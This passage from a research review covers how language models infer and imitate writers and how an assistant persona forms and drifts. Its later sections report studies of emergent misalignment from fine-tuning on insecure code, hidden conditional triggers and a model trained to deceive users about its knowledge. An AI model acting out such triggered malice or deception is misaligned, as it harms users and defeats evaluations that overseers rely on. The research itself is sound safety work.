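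Karvonen also tested how changing the skill estimate affects play, using a skill vector built from high-skill and low-skill games in the same way as a steering vector for a persona. The 16-layer model normally scored 69.6% against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Subtracting the skill vector from the model's activations reduced this to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%.

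The vector helped much more when the game began with 20 random moves, raising the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Random moves look like beginners' play, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The model apparently played badly because the opening moves looked like those of weak players, even though it could play better.

Karvonen tested only one stretch of each game, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the estimate forms. *Chessformer* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a different kind of model, which predicts human moves from the current position and some earlier ones. Including earlier positions helped most for weaker players, probably because those positions provide information about the player. Going from 7 earlier positions to 31 made virtually no difference.

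Research on chess skill also shows that a model can have information without using it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes a rating as input and predicts what a player with that rating would do. They chose positions where it blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, averaged 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. The model still represented a threat when it was imitating a beginner who would miss it.

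The researchers then retrained only the layer that turns the final activations into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83% on positions held out of training. The activations therefore already contained most of what the model needed to find the better move. Jiao and colleagues note that this shows what a new output layer can recover, but not where in the network the rating normally changes the choice.

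### Tracking a hidden source token by token

A player's skill stays roughly constant during a game. To test whether a network keeps a running posterior, researchers need a source that changes in a known way, so they can calculate the correct posterior after every token.

Like Xie and colleagues in their work on in-context learning, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used hidden Markov models for this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One of their examples is a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is 0, it came from the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and from the random step with probability 1/3. If the next digit is 1, the first must have been the fixed 0, so the observer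 knows that the random step comes next.

The observer's posterior over the hidden states is called the belief state. After each token x, Bayes' rule updates it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the current belief state as a row of probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in one hidden state, emits x and moves to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the probabilities in the numerator, so the division makes the new belief state sum to one.

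The belief state can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. In the example, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal probability both before seeing anything and after seeing 0 and then 1. The predictions are the same, but in the first case the observer knows nothing about the current position in the cycle, and in the second it knows the exact position.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on several such sources and used linear regression to map the activations to the correct belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered this fractal from the final layer's activations. When they shuffled the belief states across inputs and repeated the regression, no such pattern appeared, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting.

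For another source, where many belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, the final layer did not contain the full belief state, but the combined activations of all the layers did. Information that doesn't affect the next token can disappear before the output. The same may happen to information about the writer. If two candidate writers would continue a sentence with the same word, a probe on the last layer could fail to tell them apart at that point, even though earlier layers represent them differently.

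These networks were trained only on the artificial source. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in six ordinary language models, which had to learn each source from its output in the context. The language models read sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Their predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states at the best layer.

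When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented the belief state with the values for a different belief, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. This worked best in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have the same effect. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the replacement may have worked partly by altering the predictions directly.

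The thousands of tokens these models needed are a poor estimate of how many a base model needs to identify a writer. A model reading an invented source must learn how the source behaves as well as its current state, while a base model has already learned from pretraining how people of many kinds write.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) studied a problem closer to identifying a writer. A base model wrote ordinary-looking documents while a program steered it in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on this text alone. The direction added only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, similar to the estimates for human authors.

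An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was steered could identify the current steering direction 76.2% of the time. A probe on the new model's activations did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so even a small network can learn to track a faint hidden influence on prose. Part of this ability comes from learning ordinary language, because a control model trained on unsteered text also did better than guessing. Jerpelea did not change the activations, so the experiment shows only that the information was present.

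Models also track broader properties of real prose, such as mood and genre. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was, and did the same for genres. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the questions. Steering those activations changed the ratings in the intended direction. The model evidently formed these judgements as it read, but mood and genre are much coarser than a writer's identity.

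### Could researchers read a persona directly?

All these probes require labels, so someone has to choose a trait in advance, such as skill or authorship, and collect examples of each value. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, gwern proposes a way to find what a model has inferred about a writer without choosing the traits first.

The proposal relies on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after converting it to another form. Here the input is a list of activations a, and the intermediate form is a much longer list of features f:

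f = max(0, Wa + b),  â = Vf + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction â as close as possible to a, while penalising active features, so most features are zero for any given text. Individual features often have a recognisable meaning, such as a mention of San Francisco, whereas a single number in the original activations may mean different things depending on the others.

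To extract a persona, a researcher would run many texts by one author through the model and select the features that stay active when the topic changes. Keeping those features active should make the model write like the author. The researcher could also ask the resulting character where it comes from or how old it is, and treat its answers as the model's best guesses about the author.

This would let researchers measure directly how much text is needed to extract a persona. They could extract personas from increasingly long samples by authors whose ages are known, and plot how accurately each persona predicts its author's age. gwern also suggests training a model to predict an author's full persona from a short snippet.

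Another measure is the increase in prediction loss when a researcher fixes the features for author X while the model reads author Y. This increase shows how much the right persona improves prediction. As an illustration, gwern suggests 0.01 bits per character on social media. At four characters per token, that would be about 0.03 nats per token, which is within the range measured with per-author models.

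The proposal is untested, and several steps could fail. Many features that stay active across one author's texts are active in all English prose, so the researcher would have to compare authors to remove them. Yadav and colleagues found that most people write in more than one style, so keeping only the constant features would discard habits that appear in someone's emails but not in their essays. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly and may lose faint traces of the author. Holding the features fixed might push the model into a state that no real text produces, which would raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the writer. As a check, the researcher could hold author Y's own features fixed while the model reads Y. The loss should then fall, most of all in the first few sentences.

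## Does a model that recognises a writer also write like them?

A context often doesn't give a base model enough evidence to identify its writer. Each token sampled from the model then becomes further evidence, as in the ferry example, so the generated text tends to settle on one writer.

### How generated text settles on one writer

Suppose that a model is 60% sure it is continuing a text by writer A and 40% sure that the writer is B. The two differ in one habit. A writes "don't" instead of "do not" 80% of the time, while B does so 20% of the time. At the first opportunity, an ideal model gives "don't" a probability of

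0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

The posterior for A rises to 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86 if the program draws "don't" and falls to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27 if it draws "do not". The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each draw, is still 0.60, as the martingale property requires, but no run stays at 0.60.

After ten such choices, the model assigns more than 99% probability to A in 53% of runs and to B in 35%. In the other 12%, neither passes 99%. As the text gets longer, these runs also converge on A or B. The shares must then approach 60% and 40%, because the posterior probability of A ends up near 1 or 0 in every run while its average over all runs remains 0.60.

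A single run can therefore make the model look much more certain than it was at the start, and only many runs from the same context would reveal the uncertainty. A model that only partly recognises a writer will also imitate them only occasionally. In janus's test, GPT-4-base gave "Beth" a probability of about 6% after a comment by Beth Barnes. If that was its posterior probability that Barnes was the author, an ideal model would continue in her style in only about 6% of runs.

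More context before generation starts would make the model more likely to imitate the right writer. Raising the posterior for A from 60% to 99% takes 4.2 nats of evidence, or 84 tokens at 0.05 nats per token, and reduces the share of runs that settle on B from 40% to 1%. This arithmetic is only approximate for real models, since many of the models tested on coin flips drifted over long runs.

### Always choosing the likeliest token

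A program can also pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, "don't" starts with a probability of 0.56, so the program picks it. That raises the posterior for A, which makes "don't" even more likely next time. In every run, the posterior for A approaches 1, but the text gets less like A's because it uses "don't" at every opportunity, while A does so only 80% of the time.

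Habits that are rarely the likeliest option, such as the extra commas in the earlier example, mostly disappear.

Greedy decoding can even settle on the less likely writer, because it favours whoever is more predictable. Suppose the model gives writer A a 60% probability and writer B 40%. A opens letters with four different greetings equally often, while B uses a fifth greeting 90% of the time. Each of A's greetings then has a probability of about 0.15, and B's has 0.36, so greedy decoding picks B's. Because A never uses that greeting, the rest of the letter is also written as B.

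Most programs use something in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. If there are only two options and one has a probability of 10%, a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to about 4%. Imitation can therefore fail at this step even if the model's probabilities were right.

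### Imitating an account from its username

The best evidence that recognition and imitation are linked comes from Desai and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the name of the community. They showed each comment to Opus and asked who had written it. They counted an imitation as successful if Opus named the target account for at least one of the two comments.

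| How familiar Opus said the account was | Opus had named the account from real comments | Opus had not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 |

Opus said it knew 219 accounts that it had failed to name from their comments, but it could hardly ever imitate them recognisably. It may have known of these people without knowing how they write.

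However, Opus judged its own work, which affects the result in two ways. It might recognise its own idea of a user, such as a favourite topic, in a comment that wouldn't convince anyone who knew the account. And since it couldn't name those 219 accounts from real comments, it probably couldn't have named them from perfect imitations either. The difference between 45% and 4% may therefore reflect Opus's ability as a judge as much as its ability as a writer. A judge that can name accounts Opus can't would help separate the two.

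Even with this judge, both imitations failed for 92 of the 166 accounts that Opus knew and had named. This is only a rough sign that imitation lags behind recognition, because the comparison includes only accounts Opus had already named, and it might have failed to name some of them again from new comments.

The prompts contained no writing by the target user, so the test measured what Opus remembered about that user. Imitating an unfamiliar writer is a different task, because the model has to learn the style from the context.

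### Imitating strangers from writing samples

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models imitate the style of 400 people who wrote news articles, work emails, Reddit posts or blogs. For each test text, another model wrote a summary. The imitating model received the summary and five other texts by the same person, and had to write a text with the same content in that person's style. In a control condition, it received only the summary. All six imitating models were post-trained.

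The researchers trained one classifier to pick the author from everyone in the same collection, and another to decide whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. The table averages the results for the four models that they tested both with and without samples:

| Texts | Author in top five, no samples | Author in top five, five samples | Author in top five, real texts | "Same author", no samples | "Same author", five samples |
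|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (50 authors) | 86% | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Emails (150) | 28% | 60% | 80% | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit (100) | 19% | 30% | 90% | 53% | 61% |
| Blogs (100) | 18% | 40% | 96% | 9% | 19% |

On the top-five measure, the samples closed about 61% of the gap between no samples and real texts for emails, 29% for blogs and 15% for Reddit. The high news scores are weak evidence that the model imitated style. Journalists still ranked in the top five 86% of the time when the model had seen nothing they had written, because each journalist covers particular subjects and the summary reveals the subject. The second classifier must also have been responding largely to content, because it accepted 85% of emails written without any samples.

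The researchers then varied the number of samples from two to ten, and none of the measures changed much. Samples averaged a little over 300 words for every kind of text except news, so for those kinds the range was roughly 600 to 3,000 words.

If a lack of evidence were holding the models back, the extra samples should have helped more. But all the imitations used greedy decoding, which suppresses the less common habits that extra samples would reveal.

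The measures also gave conflicting results. A third measure compared each text to a statistical profile of each author's vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. In the follow-up tests on a subset of the authors, 83% of the blog imitations matched the right author by this measure, about the same as for real blog posts in the full collection. But the classifier that compared pairs of texts attributed only 19% of these imitations to the right author. A model can evidently match many of an author's average habits and still produce text that another method attributes to someone else.

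### When the best imitator copies

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested newer models more strictly and found that they did no better. It used the 100 of 2,144 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were most consistent in style, which should have made the task easier. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. Six models each wrote four reviews per person, two with a simple prompt and two with a prompt that added style advice and a strong instruction not to copy.

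Success was measured with a model trained to convert texts by the same person into similar lists of numbers. The distance between two reviews averaged 0.20 when one person had written both and 0.37 when different people had. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.26, the threshold that best separated the two groups.

Gemini 3 Pro's imitations had an average distance of 0.30 from the target, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 0.38. The other four models averaged more than 0.43, so their imitations were further from the target than a typical review by somebody else.

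| Model | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, prompt against copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead comes at least partly from copying. With the simple prompt, it copied nearly four sentences per review word for word from the samples. Elsewhere it changed only the product, such as by replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in a sentence about how hard it is to get a feature added. The instruction not to copy made little difference. A distance measure can't distinguish such text from real imitation, because the copied sentences are in the author's style.

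But people repeat themselves to some extent too. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each of 100 people with three others by the same person, they found 58 exact matches in total. Most of the models repeated less than that. A model that avoids every phrase in the samples will miss habits that a good imitator should reproduce, such as ending every review with the same recommendation.

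People with a more consistent style were easier to imitate. The more a person's reviews varied, the further the imitations were from them, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and lower correlations for the other models. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since any new text tends to be further from a varied set of samples than from a uniform one. People whose style differed more from everyone else's were not reliably easier or harder to imitate, although one would expect them to be easier to recognise.

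These results apply to simple prompts and a temperature of 0.7. Gupta and Ishihara cite another study in which more strategic attacks using open models got up to 78% of impersonations past verification systems.

### How one sample shifts a model's predictions

A model's generated text shows only indirectly what it learned from a writing sample. A more direct test measures how much the sample raises the probability the model gives to the author's real words. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to base models.

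The content of a text affects its probability far more than its style does, so they had to hold the content fixed. They asked a post-trained model to rewrite each text as plainly as possible. To compare texts t₁ and t₂, they gave the base model the plain version of t₁, then t₁ itself, then the plain version of t₂. The score is the average log-probability of the real t₂ as the continuation:

score(t₂ | t₁) = (1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | N(t₁), t₁, N(t₂), x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

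where N(t) is the plain version of t, and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of t₂. The plain version tells the model what t₂ will say, and t₁ shows how one writer turns plain text into their own. If the same person wrote both, t₁ should be more useful than a sample by someone else.

To attribute a text, the researchers calculated its score with each candidate's samples and chose the candidate with the highest average. They tested this on English fan fiction, using passages of at most 384 tokens, or about 290 words, and seven samples per candidate:

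| Method | Nine candidates | 5 to 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 70% | 46% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 72% | 52% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 84% | 63% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 89% | 70% |
| Best model trained to compare styles | 76% | 63% |

In the test with 5 to 20 candidates, the disputed passages came from a different fictional world than the samples, so shared characters could not have helped much. The largest base model beat models trained to identify authors, although none of the base models had that training. Larger models did not do better on a noisy collection of work emails, where all four models scored between 21% and 24%.

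The researchers also adapted the method to decide whether two texts had the same author. With a 24-billion-parameter base model, the F1 score averaged 75% across 11 datasets, while the better of two methods that asked a language model for its answer averaged 57%. This suggests that a model's probabilities can contain information about style that is missing from its answers.

This shows that a sample by the right person shifts a base model's predictions towards that person's actual wording, which is a first step towards imitation. But the score measures only whether one sample helps more than another. Suppose a sample by the right author raises the log-probability of the real text by 0.02 nats per token more than a sample by someone else does. Over 384 tokens, that adds up to 7.7 nats, which favours the right author by more than 2,000 to 1. Yet the average token is only about 2% more likely,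 a difference no reader would notice in a generated paragraph.

A model can recognise a writer accurately and still imitate them poorly. To recognise the writer, it can add up small differences over a whole text, but to imitate them it has to get each of those differences right.

In a separate measurement on Reddit posts, a sample helped most with the first few tokens of the new text and less after that, by which point the real text was also providing evidence about its style. When a model generates text, the only new evidence comes from its own output. If its first few sentences are bland, the context increasingly favours a bland writer.

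### Is post-training the cause?

The Reddit, email and review tests used only post-trained models to imitate writers, so base models may not fail in the same way. Two studies compare base and post-trained models at continuing a human text from about its first 500 words.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary in models' continuations of 8,290 English texts, from academic papers to television scripts. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and a post-trained version, and two versions of GPT-4o. The base models used most features at close to human rates. The post-trained models used some far more often than people did, even though the prompt asked them to match the style of the text. GPT-4o wrote clauses such as "leaning on his agility" 5.3 times as often as people did, and 23% of its continuations contained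 the word "tapestry".

A simple classifier could tell the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right much more often for the post-trained models' text. But the base models had their own faults, such as a tendency to repeat themselves, with one continuation using the name "Deborah" 308 times.

The larger Llama models were not noticeably closer to human style than the smaller ones, whereas larger base models were much better at telling authors apart in the fan fiction tests. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results suggest that imitation may not improve with size as quickly as recognition does.

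In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar test on British texts with 16 models. They scored each continuation on six dimensions, such as how much it tells a story and how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation. The best model was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Its average shift in style was about as large as the shift between the first and second parts of the human texts. The post-trained version failed completely on some texts, where its continuations scored nearly the same whatever the style of the original.

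Both studies provide more evidence about types of writer than about individuals. A model that continued every product review in the voice of a typical reviewer would match the human average for grammar over many reviews, but it would not sound like any of the people whose reviews it was continuing.

An editing test suggests that post-trained models move away from a person's style even when given that person's whole text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), minimal edits by several models increased the use of adjectives in people's essays by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. When people revised essays themselves, these proportions typically changed by less than 5%. The models could have kept the style without inferring it, by leaving most of the words unchanged.

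Post-training also makes a model's texts more alike. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites research in which training on human preferences significantly reduced the diversity of a model's output. Much like a low temperature, this would affect imitation by removing the less likely options that distinguish one writer from another.

Temperature seems to matter less than we would expect from the earlier arithmetic. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1. One exception was a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text without a chat format, which did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0. But their six dimensions describe broad features of a text, so the test could have missed the loss of one person's rarer habits.

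Post-training is therefore a likely cause of the generic style, but perhaps not the only cause of poor imitation. No study seems to have compared how well a base model and its post-trained version imitate private individuals when given the same writing samples. A fair test would use a temperature of 1 and a judge that wrote none of the imitations, and would check for copying. It would also include new texts by the same people, to show how high a perfect imitation would score.

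### What more context adds

For a writer whose style the model has learned well, the context mainly has to identify the writer. For some Reddit accounts, a username was enough, without any writing samples. More text can then show which of the writer's styles to imitate, such as that of their emails or essays, but the training data may already contain far more of their writing than a prompt could hold. Extra context is less likely to help when the model has learned the style but fails to reproduce it.

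A model has to learn a private individual's style almost entirely from the prompt, and some habits take more text to learn than others. In two posts of 320 words each, the measured share of words followed by a comma would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell 10% from 5%. A favourite phrase that the writer uses once every 2,000 words on average would probably be missing from those two posts, but there is an 80% chance that it would appear in ten. Extra samples should therefore mostly help with rarer habits, which the models Wang and colleagues tested apparently failed to pick up or use.

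Which samples the researchers chose mattered more than how many. When they chose five samples on the same topic as the new text, the share of imitations for which the right author ranked in the top five fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of the person's range.

Adding up to 50 words from the opening of the real text led an AI-text detector to classify more of the continuations as human. For blogs, the share rose from 9% to 22%. But the attribution scores fell for every kind of text except Reddit posts. A real opening may help a model sound human without making it sound more like the author.

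Models need much less text to imitate a broad type of writer. A 500-word opening was enough for a large base model to match the average style of English texts from many genres. Neither study tried shorter openings, so the minimum could be lower. Given the same 500 words, post-trained models often drifted towards their usual style, and more text of the same kind may not prevent this.

Some kinds of context make a model match a writer's style less closely. When Milička and colleagues added ChatGPT's long standard instructions to the prompt, GPT-3.5's style shifted considerably towards that of newer OpenAI models.

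## What does this mean for keeping an AI assistant in character?

Developers want an AI assistant to stay the same character whatever its context contains. But a model uses that same context to work out whose text it is continuing, so a conversation can supply evidence for a different character.

### An assistant made from context alone

A base model can act as a rough assistant without any post-training. Askell, Bai and colleagues did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by placing 14 invented conversations before each user's request. The AI in each conversation was polite, helpful and accurate. Together, the conversations came to 4,600 words, or roughly 6,100 tokens, about three quarters of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once.

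None of the conversations in the prompt showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, and larger models did better on a test of harmlessness. The prompt seems to have identified a type of character, and the models filled in traits such a character usually has. A prompt with only one conversation did somewhat worse when people compared the answers. That comparison included no prompts of intermediate length, so it doesn't show how many conversations a model needs.

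Context gives a model evidence about the current document, while fine-tuning changes its predictions about documents in general. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new document, though it will pick up the pattern if the document starts listing numbers in order.

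They also found a way to move the prompt's effect into the weights, which they call context distillation. It trains a model to predict text without the prompt as the original model does with it, by minimising

D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. In Bayesian terms, the posterior after reading the prompt becomes the new prior. The distilled model behaved much like the prompted one and left the whole context free, although people preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

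### The persona selection model

Companies now do much more post-training, but Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still a character. According to their persona selection model, published in February 2026, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves.

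Post-training therefore acts like a strong prior for the Assistant, as well as changing what the Assistant is like. Suppose that it raises the Assistant's prior probability to 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9. A text that favoured some other speaker by 0.05 nats per token would cancel this after about 140 tokens on average. A text that fitted both speakers equally well would never do so, however long it was. (These figures are invented.)

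Some of the evidence for the model comes from what assistants write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human writer would. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

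Training a model on facts about a character can also affect how it plays that character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but not on any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Other evidence comes from features inside the network. Features found in base models mostly represent similar concepts after post-training, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that steering vectors for personality traits, extracted early in pretraining, still work on the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make post-training seem to change the model less than it does.

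Minder and colleagues added an invented persona's comments to the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, their model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for a model trained without the comments, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. This suggests that both stages matter, with pretraining making the persona available and post-training selecting it.

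### How complete is this account?

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but not that it explains everything. One of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that assigned one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The message ended just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's.

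In one version, heads meant a task the Assistant prefers and tails meant one it avoids. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or only that post-training gives every character some of the Assistant's traits.

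They also describe a hypothetical model that developers train to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users, and studying the Assistant's traits wouldn't reveal how.

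More post-training gives a network more chances to learn goals that belong to no persona. Marks and colleagues did not find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think this could change.

### What training examples imply about the Assistant

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every new conversation, unlike the effects of examples in the context.

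The persona selection model explains this result by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would put an unrequested security flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed program then provides about 3.9 nats (ln 50) of evidence for malice, and three would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about even odds. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants might include it 90% of the time, so the program would provide no evidence of malice.

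Real fine-tuning is much less efficient than this. The datasets contain thousands of examples, yet the resulting models still answer many questions normally. Marks and colleagues themselves think equating fine-tuning with Bayesian updating is too strong.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a training method based on the same reasoning. During training, they add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and they leave that instruction out when the model is in use. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often wrote in capitals afterwards but almost never in Spanish. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of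 insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

The instruction has to account for the trait. One that described a coding assistant but didn't mention the flaws failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model about two characters, Alice, who writes in capitals, and Bob, who writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good instruction makes the unwanted answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that instructions tend to work better if they elicit the trait more strongly before training.

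With these methods, a model can still act as the malicious character in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt made the questions resemble the coding examples.

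In another test, the training data contained poisonous recipes, but only for fish dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation left similar triggers, including some instructions with the opposite meaning. Using training examples that came from the model itself or included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when the context contains certain cues. A model can therefore pass the usual tests and still behave badly in contexts like those it was trained on.

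### Is it really a change of character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

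They then compared fine-tuned models with models given either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. These results suggest that context and fine-tuning can both produce harmful answers, but in response to different prompts.

The average for the evil instruction combines models whose values range from −0.66 to +0.69. The main correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which remove much of the variation between individual prompts. The results are still good evidence against a switch to one malicious character in every context. They fit better with conditional personas, since a context that resembles the training data would make the malicious character more likely.

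Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also makes a model worse at playing characters in general. They had four models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent. In a Qwen model, the activations for different personas varied along fewer dimensions than before.

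Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across the four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because none of the models scored detectably lower on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

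Costa and Vicente present this as an addition to the persona selection model. Training could make the Assistant more malicious and also blur the distinctions between characters. If it does both, instructing the model to play a better character may be less effective than usual.

### Measuring drift during a conversation

Even if training produces the right character, the model may move away from it as a conversation continues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

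Researchers can also measure drift in a model's activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making things up. They built the vectors from opposite instructions, such as to be evil and to be kind. As Marks and colleagues describe the results, training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move a model along these vectors.

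In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction for the Assistant as a whole. They had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for a model's ordinary answers minus the average for its answers in those roles. When the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant end, the text more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people, so the axis seems to exist in some form before post-training.

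To measure drift, they had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

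An estimate of who a fixed speaker is shouldn't depend so heavily on the latest message, because earlier messages are evidence too. The axis may partly measure the tone that suits a message, as well as the model's estimate of who is speaking.

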